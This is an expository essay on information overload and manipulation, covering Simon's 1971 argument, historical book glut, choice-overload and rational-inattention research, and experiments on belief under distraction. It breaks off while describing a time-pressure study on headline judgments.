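# Information overload and manipulation: how abundant information changes what people believe and decide

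## From scarce information to scarce attention

Information overload is a state in which a person or institution receives more relevant information than it can process in the time available. The definition specifies relevant information because junk that a reader can discard at a glance uses little attention, while forty documents that all bear on a decision due tomorrow use a great deal. Attention is the limited capacity to notice, read and think about information, and it runs short because every item received uses some of it. Psychologists, economists, historians and philosophers have all studied the problem. Security researchers have joined them more recently, because people who cannot read everything have to choose what to read, and others can influence that choice.

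Some of that influence is manipulation, defined here as influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides rather than giving them good reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary, but even this rough definition distinguishes manipulation from overload. A university library holds more than any student could read, but it doesn't manipulate students. A lender does manipulate borrowers by putting the one expensive clause on page 31 of a contract and counting on them to stop reading before then. Philosophers call an environment "epistemic flooding" when it routinely confronts people with more information than they can diligently process, whether or not anyone intends it.

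### Simon's argument

Most modern discussion goes back to "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. The blog Conversable Economist reprints its main passages. Simon started with a pair of rabbits, one male and one female, that his neighbours had bought their daughter. The neighbourhood was now rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce, which rabbits eat. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

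The recipient therefore bears most of the cost of information. Simon told his friends to calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. A reader who spends an hour a day on the paper, and values that hour at $30, gives up nearly $11,000 worth of time a year, on top of the subscription. The sender bears none of this cost, so has little reason to be brief.

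Simon drew a rule for designing organisations from this. A new computer system or department reduces everyone else's reading only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. If it takes over *A* hours of their reading and gives them *B* hours of new reading, it saves them *A* − *B* hours, and it adds to their reading if *B* is larger. Only information they used to receive counts towards *A*, so a digest of journals that nobody in the firm was reading adds to their reading however short it is.

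*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes his example of the mistake, a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind on incoming dispatches whenever world events quickened. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could read everything the printers would produce.

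Simon's rule measures only the volume of information. A clerk who condenses two hundred dispatches into two pages satisfies it, but also decides what the minister will never see. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel, had a related worry. He described attention as a cycle of noticing that something does not fit, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing and carrying out a response, and learning from the result. This cycle depends on memory as well as focus, and Deutsch wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate a relevant fact. Caulfield considers this a good corrective to Simon's preference for leanness. Deutsch's point is also the more important one for understanding manipulation, because Simon's rule covers how much an organisation should filter but not who does the filtering or for whose benefit.

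### Withholding and selecting

Where information is scarce, a ruler or a church can control belief by withholding it. Before printing, every copy of a text had to be written out by hand, as the Harvard Gazette's *Ye olde information overload* (2010) describes. Censorship is practical when a text has few copies and few owners. The authorities can license the people who make books, own the main sources, or burn what they dislike.

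Abundance makes it harder to suppress information by destroying copies, since one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Readers' time is still scarce, however, so control shifts to influencing what they select, by putting one item first, making another look urgent, or making a third so long that hardly anyone finishes it. Senders compete for attention in the same ways. Goldhaber argued in *The Attention Economy and the Net* that information has value only if it receives attention, which makes every information technology an attention technology too.

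Martin Shubik, an economist on the 1971 panel, applied this point to fraud. He said that full accounts do not protect the average stockholder, because one can "easily swindle the unwary by supplying them with financial details and footnotes" that they do not understand. Such a swindler withholds nothing and may well comply with every disclosure rule. This makes the deception harder to notice than censorship, since a stockholder who has all the documents has every reason to feel informed.

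Withholding information and selecting it have existed side by side since at least the early modern period. The Jesuit Antonio Possevino recommended a select library over a universal one, and the historian Ann Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, describes his selection as "aggressively purged". Such a list helped students who faced too many books, but it also censored their reading. People accept the selector because the selection helps them. A government today can still censor by blocking some sites, and it can bury what gets through under its own posts.

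### An old complaint and some new conditions

Scholars were already complaining in antiquity that there were too many books, as Blair (2011) recounts in *Too Much to Know*. Seneca mocked people who collected more than they could read. In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais gave "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory" as his reasons for condensing all the authors he had been able to read into one compendium, the *Speculum maius*. Conrad Gesner, who tried to catalogue every known book, complained in 1545 of their "confusing and harmful abundance". In 1685 Adrien Baillet feared that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, unless somebody separated those worth saving from the rest.

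According to Blair, a typical French royal magistrate owned about sixty books in the late fifteenth century. Montaigne had around a thousand a century later, and Montesquieu had more than three thousand in the early eighteenth century. Readers coped by selecting, sorting and storing, with help from alphabetical indexes, encyclopedias, collections of excerpts and eventually book reviews. Many of these aids were themselves enormous. Baillet's guide to what was worth reading ran to nine volumes and was only half finished. Seventeenth-century scholars blamed a decline in learning on the growing use of shortcuts and reference works.

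This record is a reason to be cautious about treating overload as a modern problem that human minds cannot handle, since learned Europeans managed it, with effort. But the people whose complaints Blair describes were mostly scholars dealing with books they had looked for, and everyone who bought a given reference work got the same text.

Printing made copies cheap, but somebody still had to write the text, set it in type and buy the paper. Copying a digital file now costs almost nothing, and language models have made composing a new text almost free as well. Readers still have to spend time and attention on each text, so the imbalance that Simon described has become extreme. Recommendation algorithms, which rank posts and videos separately for each user, can also show two neighbours different material on the same morning. Critics could point to a misleading page in a book, but they may not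 know what another person's feed contains.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to 2026. They ran the text through AI detectors and corrected for false positives and false negatives. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

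Other studies find a lower share of AI text, or little recent growth in it. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 33% for pages written only in English. Method explains some of the gap, though how much is unclear. The 10% is the share that a single detector flagged, with no correction for what it missed, while the 33% leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Newer pages show far more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date at all, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at new articles and listicles and found that the mainly AI-written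 share has stayed near half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). That is well short of the 90% of online content that Europol, in a 2022 report, expected by 2026, a forecast cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

All these figures describe supply, so they don't show how much of what people read is now written by AI. Pages that nobody opens take up no attention, and AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest links. Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI share at 27.5% for the least connected sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and 11.6% for the few hundred most central sites.

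### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), by Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson and colleagues, treats the condition of a society's information as a security problem. It was a joint project of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Alan Turing Institute and the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Its subject is epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes how workshop participants worked through six invented crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state of "epistemic babble" in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they mapped who might interfere with the flow of information,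 and at what point.

Four themes kept recurring:

- Adversaries can spread false and misleading material more easily and more widely than before.
- Abundant information spreads attention thin. Essential messages then fail to reach everyone who needs them, and those who provide information start to trade truth against whatever catches the eye.
- Insular communities that reject challenges to their views form quickly online and persist, and strong group identity deepens polarisation.
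- Technologies that stand between source and reader, such as recommendation algorithms and language software, make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

Only the point about attention being spread thin is directly about overload, but overload makes the other problems worse. Checking an unfamiliar source takes time that a reader with two hundred other items waiting does not have.

The workshops produced structured expert judgement about imaginary events, which is a reasonable way to find weak points but not to learn how often they fail. In the International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger acknowledges that good information has never been easier to make accessible, and she locates the difficulty in how people receive it. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, bases the case for concern on a rise in the level of epistemic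 security that a society needs to meet the risks it faces. On that argument, a society can fall behind even if its information gets no worse.

A successor, Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), came from the think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Thirty experts met in September 2025 and developed four scenarios, which Seger (2026) describes in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*: a bank run that disinformation and deepfakes set off, a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system with corrupted digital records, and a foreign power that uses its hold over digital infrastructure as leverage. The experts arrived at seven priorities for government:

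- local and regional news
- media literacy
- proof of where content comes from
- cybersecurity
- management of AI risks
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- the state's own preparedness

Seger credits similar exercises with having anticipated communication failures during COVID-19, though without a tally of the predictions that failed this is weak support.

Her real cases are more informative. In 2019 false rumours about Metro Bank circulated on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew money even though the bank was solvent. Its share price really was falling, which made the rumours somewhat more believable. After an attack in Southport in 2024, official information came late, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread before riots broke out. Overload only partly explains what happened in Southport. People there had plenty of posts to read, but reliable information was still very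 scarce, so a prompt official statement might have helped more than any reduction in the number of posts.

### How overload becomes manipulation

Simon was fairly relaxed about the danger. In 1971 he said that people had always lived among neighbours who told tall tales and talkers too quick to refute on the spot, and had learned to protect themselves. His father had taught him the rule "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", because by the next day one has usually found the flaw in the argument.

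The salesman's visit is a simple example of how overload becomes manipulation. The customer can weigh only so many claims a minute, so he needs a rule for selecting among them. Psychologists call such a rule a shortcut or heuristic, a quick way of judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. His might be that an argument he cannot answer is probably sound. The salesman has met many customers who reason this way, so he talks fast. The manipulation can fail at any of these steps. A customer who feels overwhelmed may ask the salesman to leave, and one whose shortcut is to sleep on every purchase gives him very little to exploit.

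## What happens to a decision when information exceeds capacity

According to the inverted-U hypothesis, the quality of a decision rises as information increases, then levels off and eventually falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. For example, someone buying a washing machine will usually choose better after reading three reviews than after reading none. Thirty reviews may help a little more, but three hundred could leave the buyer too tired to notice the one that mentions leaks.

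The fall in decision quality is the disputed part of the curve. Few people doubt that the thirtieth review adds less than the first, but a buyer who stops reading there may lose nothing by skipping the other 270. In that case the curve flattens out and never turns down. Extra information makes the decision worse only if it hides better information or uses up effort the buyer needed for it. Anyone who floods people with documents to mislead them relies on at least one of these effects, because the tactic would fail if readers could always pick out the useful pages and skip the rest.

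### Experiments on shoppers

In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974), Jacoby and colleagues gave 192 housewives different numbers of brands to choose from and different amounts of information about each. They concluded that their results "tend to confirm" a finite limit on how much information consumers can use effectively. If extra information makes choices worse, a law that forces firms to disclose more could harm the shoppers it is meant to protect.

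Naresh Malhotra and other researchers challenged the early findings. In experiments of this kind, the share of correct choices falls as brands are added, even if nobody is overloaded, because a shopper who picks at random will find the best of four brands a quarter of the time but the best of sixteen only one time in sixteen. "Load" is also hard to express as a single number. Comparing four brands on twelve facts each involves the same 48 facts as comparing twelve brands on four, but the tasks are different, and a lucky guess is less likely with twelve brands.

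Later work did not settle the matter. UCLA Anderson Review's *Did You Forget, or Never Know?* reports that a 1982 experiment in the *Journal of Consumer Research* found "dysfunctional effects" when shoppers had more than ten products to choose from, or at least fifteen attributes to judge them by. In 1987 Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin concluded that consumers cannot shield themselves from too much information, and that how much is too much depends on the information's average quality as well as its quantity. Critics replied that Keller and Staelin's data did not clearly demonstrate overload.

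In *Consumer choice and information*, Grether and Wilde (1984) separated relevant from irrelevant information. Their subjects screened out irrelevant information quite well, and the quality of their choices depended on the number of attributes that mattered to them, not on the number described. Grether and Wilde found only weak evidence of overload, in cases where many attributes mattered and subjects had information on all of them. These results fit the definition of overload as an excess of relevant information.

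### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

People tend to stop looking for information once they feel sure enough, so their confidence matters as well as their accuracy. In *Additional information*, Collins describes a study of handicappers who predicted the winners of ten-horse races. With five pieces of information, they picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%. With ten pieces, they still picked 17% but expected 24%. With forty, they were no more accurate but expected to pick more than 30%.

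These figures don't show an inverted U, since accuracy stayed flat. The harm is that the handicappers became worse at judging how good their predictions were, and a gambler who thinks a prediction has a 30% chance of being right when it has a 17% chance will bet too much. In three studies reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2013) also found that extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They suggest that people do not allow for the mental limits that keep them from making good use of the information they receive.

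Too much information can also reduce confidence. Research from 2004 on online shopping, also cited by the UCLA Anderson Review, found that overloaded consumers were less confident, less satisfied and more confused. The difference may lie in the task, since a handicapper with forty statistics can use a few of them to support a hunch, while a shopper with forty similar products has to justify rejecting thirty-nine. A seller could use either effect, by giving customers supporting details until they feel confident enough to stop checking, or by giving them so many options that they give up and accept whatever is on offer.

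### Too many jams

Psychologists have studied the shopper's situation as choice overload, the idea that adding options can make people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 2000, and *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes it. Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, and gave everyone who approached a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but 30% of those who saw the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one.

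In a second experiment, participants chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those choosing from 30 enjoyed it more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group, and only 12% took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the jam study's tenfold difference in sales. Scheibehenne repeated the study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates in a laboratory, and an attempt with jelly beans also failed.

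Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined every experiment they could find, published or not, which gave them 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The choices ranged from coffee and pens to mutual funds and dating partners. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. They expressed each result as the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, with positive values meaning the larger set did harm. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, which is practically zero.

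The results behind that average varied more than chance would readily explain, with some experiments finding strong harm from extra options and others a strong benefit. When Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the variation disappeared and the average stayed near zero. People who knew the product or already had clear preferences did better with more options. Published articles reported overload more often than unpublished manuscripts did, and later experiments found less of it than earlier ones. Both patterns suggest that the first dramatic results exaggerated the effect.

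Some of the experiments in the analysis varied how much information people had about each option. In one, people chose a pencil from either 6 or 30. The larger set did no harm when the descriptions covered one attribute (an effect of −0.12), but when they covered six, the effect was 0.81, slightly larger than in the original jam study. An experiment with music players showed the same reversal between four attributes and nine. Time pressure had a similar influence on a choice of chocolates, raising the effect from 0.08 to 1.21, although with only 21 people in each comparison the exact numbers mean little. People can apparently manage thirty options if they can compare them at a glance, but have much more difficulty if they must read about each one.

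Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, looked for such conditions systematically in 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They found four that make overload more likely:

- the set of options is complex
- the decision is difficult, for instance because time is short
- people are unsure what they prefer
- people want to make the choice with as little effort as possible

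After allowing for these conditions, Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect. This is compatible with an average effect of zero across studies, because that average depends on how many easy and hard choices researchers happened to test. The jam study does not show that a shop should halve its range. But all four conditions are present when a tired person must pick an unfamiliar insurance policy by five o'clock.

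Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that experiments on choice overload disagree because satisfaction follows an inverted U as the number of options grows. More options bring benefits, such as a better chance of a good match, and drawbacks, such as the effort of comparing them. Satisfaction peaks where the drawbacks of one more option start to outweigh its benefits. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so their results depend on where the peak lies relative to those sizes. If satisfaction peaks at 15 jams and declines equally on both sides, an experiment comparing 6 jams with 24 finds no effect, even though overload is real. If the shoppers know jam well and their peak moves to 20, they are more satisfied with the larger display. If they are in a hurry and it moves to 10, they are more satisfied with the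 smaller one.

Zhang and Xu show mathematically that a curve with a shifting peak produces a recognisable pattern across conflicting results. They find this pattern in the published experiments and conclude that choice overload exists. The argument is ingenious but indirect, since experiments with two set sizes cannot trace a curve. It also doesn't establish how many options are too many in general, because the number changes with the person and the task.

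### Giving up halfway

*Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on what people do when they face a large set of options. The 621 participants, recruited online, were offered options in the form of sums, each with five additions or subtractions. Each option was worth its total in money, so the researchers knew the value of every option, while participants had to do the arithmetic. One option, the default, appeared at the top of the screen with its value shown. Below it were 1, 10, 15 or 20 others, which participants had to work through in a fixed order, and the researchers could see where each person stopped.

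In one experiment, participants chose the default more often when the set of options was larger. Most of this effect came from people who started looking through the options and stopped before they reached one better than the default. The further down the list the first better option was, the more often they settled for the default. Earlier explanations of choice overload assumed that people avoid large sets altogether, or take a large range as a sign of low quality and don't bother to look.

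Participants were more likely to stop searching after a run of bad options. They knew that each list came from either a good pool of options or a poor one, so such a run was a reason to suspect the poor one. They also grew less willing to continue the longer they searched, apparently from fatigue. Both reactions can be sensible. A customer who tastes four mediocre jams may reasonably leave the shop, even if the fifth is excellent.

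These results help explain how a seller could exploit a long list without hiding anything on it. He could put the weak alternatives first and the strong ones at the bottom, so that customers would assume the rest were weak too. De Lara and Dean point out that the order of the options affects whether people take the default. Working out sums for money is very different from choosing a mortgage, but it allowed them to identify the better option with certainty, which isn't possible when people choose between jams. They also report that Dean and colleagues showed in 2022 that earlier tests had too little statistical power, and that this kind of overload is probably more common than those tests suggested.

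### A model of costly attention

In the economic theory of rational inattention, people choose how much to find out, and they stop looking when learning more would take too much effort. Matějka and McKay applied the theory to choices between separate options, such as job candidates, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015).

The employer in their model begins with some beliefs about how good each candidate is, decides what to ask in the interviews, and then hires whoever looks best. Matějka and McKay measure uncertainty by entropy, a standard quantity from information theory, and charge the employer an amount *L* for each unit of uncertainty she expects to remove. This is much like charging a fee for every yes-or-no question. She may ask about anything, and she stops when the fee for another question would be more than the answer is likely to be worth.

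If she does this as well as possible, the chance that she chooses option *i* is

*P*ᵢ = *P*⁰ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ / *L*) ÷ Σⱼ *P*⁰ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ / *L*)

Here *v*ᵢ is the true value of option *i*, and *P*⁰ᵢ is the chance that she would choose it before looking into any of the options. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the chances add up to 1. When attention takes no effort, she always picks the best option. When it takes too much effort to be worthwhile, the true values drop out of the formula, and she picks whatever seemed best at the start.

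Suppose one option is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and *P*⁰ for the better one is 0.3. If attention takes little effort, with *L* = 0.25, then exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6. The better option scores 0.3 × 54.6, or about 16.4, and the worse one scores 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. The chance of choosing the better option is 16.4 divided by 17.1, or about 0.96. If attention takes a lot of effort, with *L* = 2, then exp(1/2) is about 1.65, and the chance of choosing the better option falls to about 0.41.

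If someone raises *P*⁰ for the better option from 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps by listing it first, the chance that a person chooses it rises only from 0.96 to 0.98 when attention takes little effort. When attention takes a lot of effort, the chance rises from 0.41 to 0.62, an increase about ten times as large.

This example fixes *P*⁰ for illustration, but in the full model it follows from the person's prior beliefs and how much effort attention takes. Suppose she knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and she initially gives the option that is actually better a 30% chance of being worth 1. Solving Matějka and McKay's equations for this case gives an even stronger result, shown in the last two rows of the table.

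| Starting point | Chance of choosing the better option, *L* = 0.25 | Chance of choosing the better option, *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *P*⁰ fixed at 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| *P*⁰ fixed at 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Prior belief of 30%, full model | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prior belief of 50%, full model | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The zero appears because a person for whom attention takes this much effort, and who already leans towards the worse option, has no reason to look at all, so she takes the option she favoured at the start. With *L* = 2, this happens whenever her prior belief in the better option is below about 38%, but with *L* = 0.25 it happens only below 2%. Giving an overloaded person an early impression that makes further checking seem pointless may therefore be enough to manipulate her, even without a convincing case.

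Higher stakes counteract this. In the formula, multiplying every value by eight has the same effect as dividing *L* by eight, which is the difference between the two columns of the table. So people should examine a house more carefully than a sandwich before buying it. But the paperwork for a house is also much longer and harder to read, which raises *L* again.

### Defaults, first impressions and salience

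The person in this model can never be worse off for having more options or material, because she can ignore whatever is not worth her attention. Rational inattention alone therefore produces a curve that flattens, not an inverted U. For the curve to fall, the model needs another assumption, for instance that a larger pile makes each useful fact harder to find. de Lara and Dean mention a similar 2025 model by Natan, in which attention takes more effort as the number of options increases. People may also be worse than the model assumes at judging what to ignore, as the overconfidence that Tsai and colleagues observed would suggest.

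Others can exploit even a person who chooses optimally what to ignore, because her choice depends on what she already believes. Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveller who can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. The train is certain to be worth 1/2. Each bus is equally likely to be fast and worth 1, or slow and worth 0. If the traveller believes that when one bus is slow the other is usually fast, she will spend her effort finding out which bus to take. When the link between the buses is strong enough, she stops considering the train, although both buses may turn out to be slow. A campaign that presents an issue as a contest between two proposals could stop people from considering a third in the same way.

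Adding an option can also change what people find out about the others. In a second example, a person is content with a safe option and doesn't investigate a risky one that probably pays nothing. When a third option is added that could bring a large gain or a large loss, she has a reason to find out what the circumstances are, and she sometimes discovers that the risky option she had ignored is the best of the three. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore influences what people bother to learn, as well as what they can choose. This influence need not be harmful, since here it led her to a better choice.

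Matějka and McKay also assume that people direct their attention wherever it is most useful, but psychologists have found that some things attract attention regardless. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien cite experiments in which stimuli that people associated with a reward distracted them from a task, even when the stimuli were irrelevant to it. A bright discount badge on a web page may similarly draw a shopper's attention, leaving less time for the cancellation terms.

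Defaults, first impressions and salience all gain influence as attention becomes scarcer, whoever controls them. An American study of workplace pensions, also described by Scheibehenne and colleagues, found that the more plans a company offered, the fewer of its employees joined any of them. This is only a correlation, and companies with many plans may differ in other ways. But if the length of the list did discourage people, an employer could help by enrolling everyone in a low-fee, well-diversified plan and letting them opt out. An employer could also enrol them in a high-fee plan in the same way, and the employees who never read the list would be just as likely to stay in it.

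## Whether overloaded people believe more falsehoods

If a shortage of attention made people believe whatever they were told, a liar could succeed just by keeping his audience busy. That would be more dangerous than employees leaving a list of pension plans unread, since they may still end up in a good one. Since about 1990, psychologists have tested whether people become this credulous by giving them very little time to learn or judge claims, or by adding a second task that creates cognitive load (demand on working memory).

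### Believing first and checking later

The experiments grew out of a disagreement between the seventeenth-century philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it and that people can reject it only afterwards.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert drew a testable prediction from this. If Spinoza was right, believing a claim takes no effort, while rejecting it is a further step that requires time and attention. An interruption before that step should leave people believing things they would otherwise have rejected. If Descartes was right, an interruption should leave people undecided and impair their judgment of true and false claims equally.

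*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) describes a 1990 experiment in which Gilbert and two colleagues tested this with statements about Hopi words. Participants read a statement such as "A tica is a fox" for eight seconds, and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials they also had to respond to a tone as fast as they could, which left them less attention for that word. Later they had to recall whether each statement was true or false. The tone reduced accuracy for false statements from 55% to 35%, but made almost no difference for true ones (58% with the tone, 55% without).

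In the best-known experiment, reported in *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports. True statements appeared in black and false ones in red, so readers knew which details to ignore. The false details made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half the readers also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. These distracted readers recommended prison sentences nearly twice as long when the false details were aggravating as when they were mitigating. Among undistracted readers, the difference was only about a year. In another experiment, time pressure similarly increased the influence of false information on how much participants liked a student.

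If these results apply generally, overload would help a liar deceive people even when they have been warned that his claims are false, as long as they are too busy to use the warning.

### What distracted people do with a claim

Hasson and colleagues suspected that the Hopi statements were a special case. Learning that a tica is not a fox tells a person almost nothing, since the word could mean anything else. She can only store this as "tica, fox, false", and if an interruption makes her lose the last part, she will remember that a tica is a fox. But if she learns that George does not own a television, she can form an idea of what he is like, perhaps bookish, and doesn't need a separate "false" label.

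One experiment tested 20 students using faces paired with statements about each person. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true when knowing that a statement was false revealed little about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Interruptions had no such effect when knowing this revealed more.

In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement about someone and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. After reading that a man thinks things turn out for the best, for example, they might see "optimist". Students recognised such words faster when they knew the statement was true than when they did not yet know. If Spinoza were right, they should have been equally fast in both cases, because they would have believed the statement either way. Both samples were very small, but the results are consistent with each other.

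In *Plausibility matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment after registering their plans in advance, and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not extend to implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. A distracted person therefore has some protection against wild stories, but much less against lies that sound like ordinary news.

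People may also have been guessing. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, showed students silent eight-second clips of people talking, each followed by the word "truth" or "lie". A tone interrupted some of the trials. Later the students saw a photograph of each speaker and tried to recall the word. Those who had to answer either "truth" or "lie" chose "truth" 56% of the time after an interruption and 47% of the time without one. Other students could also answer "unsure". When they gave a definite answer, they chose "truth" 51% of the time after an interruption and 48% of the time without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

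Street and Kingstone conclude that distraction leaves people undecided, as Descartes would expect. People who must answer anyway guess "truth", because most speakers are honest most of the time. When they expect lies, they guess "lie", as police officers tend to do with suspects. The students answered "unsure" only 10% of the time, so the comparison depends on a fairly small change in behaviour, although a separate statistical test also supported there being no effect.

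Someone scrolling through posts can leave most claims undecided, but a juror has to reach a verdict and a customer has to buy or leave. A manipulator who can force a decision may gain from distracting people even if the distraction doesn't make them believe anything.

Later work has weakened the crime reports as evidence that distraction makes people believe falsehoods. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to similar reports in French. A man and a woman took turns reading, and the students knew which of them was reading false statements. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*. False details influenced both groups' judgments by about the same amount. Counting verbs made students worse at remembering all kinds of statements, but it did not make them especially likely to mistake false ones for true.

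A second experiment, with 43 students, followed the original more closely, using coloured text on a screen and a digit task. Distraction again did not increase the influence of the false details. The distracted students got only 18% of the digit trials right, so they may have neglected the task, but they still remembered the statements less accurately than the undistracted students did.

Pantazi and colleagues therefore found a stronger bias towards treating claims as true than Gilbert had reported, because it affected even people who were paying full attention. They suspect that the bias arises after people have understood a claim, when they remember its content but forget that it was false. It was much weaker when students read the statements one at a time in a list instead of as part of a story. A story probably makes false details harder to separate from true ones, since they all help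 to explain the same events. Someone who tells a coherent false story may therefore have little need to distract people.

Porot and Mandelbaum still defend the Spinozan theory. In *Belief*, they argue that the mind accepts claims automatically and rejects them through a separate, effortful system, which fails under cognitive load. Besides Gilbert's experiments, they cite the finding that repetition makes claims seem truer, even some that people know to be false. They also think that people readily reject claims when they expect an attack on beliefs they care about, and allow that people in a sceptical frame of mind can reject claims quickly. That allowance makes the theory consistent with some of the results that seemed to count against it, but less useful for predicting when distraction will make someone believe a lie. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people often misremember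 plausible falsehoods as true, especially when knowing that they are false is uninformative.

### Less discerning or more credulous

Most of Gilbert's participants were told which statements were true. News readers usually have to judge that for themselves, and they can go wrong in two ways. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones (discernment) may decline, or their general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the claim (response bias) may change.

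Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for the study of the senses, separates the two. It uses the share of true headlines that people call true, *H*, and the share of false headlines that they call true, *FA* (for "false alarms"). The measures of discernment, *d′*, and of response bias, *c*, are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] ÷ 2

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes zero, higher percentages become positive and lower ones become negative. Someone who cannot tell true from false at all has a *d′* of zero. A negative *c* means the person leans towards "true", and a positive *c* means they lean towards "false".

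Suppose a group of readers rates as true 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Their *d′* is the difference between *z*(70%), which is 0.524, and *z*(40%), which is −0.253, or 0.78. The table shows three ways overload might change their answers.

| Readers | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before overload | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
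| Less discerning | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| More credulous | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| More sceptical | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Belief in false headlines rises by 10 percentage points among readers who become less discerning and by 12 among readers who become more credulous, so the two groups would be hard to distinguish in an experiment that used only false headlines. But the credulous readers also believe more true headlines, while the less discerning readers believe fewer. A propagandist who wants people to accept his story would therefore prefer a credulous audience, though a less discerning one is enough if he only wants people to stop trusting accurate reports.

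### Judging headlines in a hurry

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested the effect of haste on 1,635 people recruited online. About a thousand judged political headlines, and the rest judged neutral ones. In the main condition, participants first had to memorise a pattern of five dots in a grid and judge a headline within seven seconds. They then judged the same headline with no time limit and nothing to memorise.

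Participants believed more false headlines in their hurried answers than in their considered ones, but about as many true ones. Hurrying mainly reduced their discernment, and also made them slightly more likely to answer "true". Bago and colleagues also tested whether people use extra time to defend their own political side, as some psychologists have argued. They found no sign of this. Time to think reduced belief in false headlines whichever party the headlines favoured, and left the partisan gap unchanged.

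The experiment combined the dots with the deadline, so it cannot show which of them did the harm. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a deadline alone. Their 760 American participants judged 32 political headlines, half of them false, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some participants had unlimited time, while the others had six seconds per headline.

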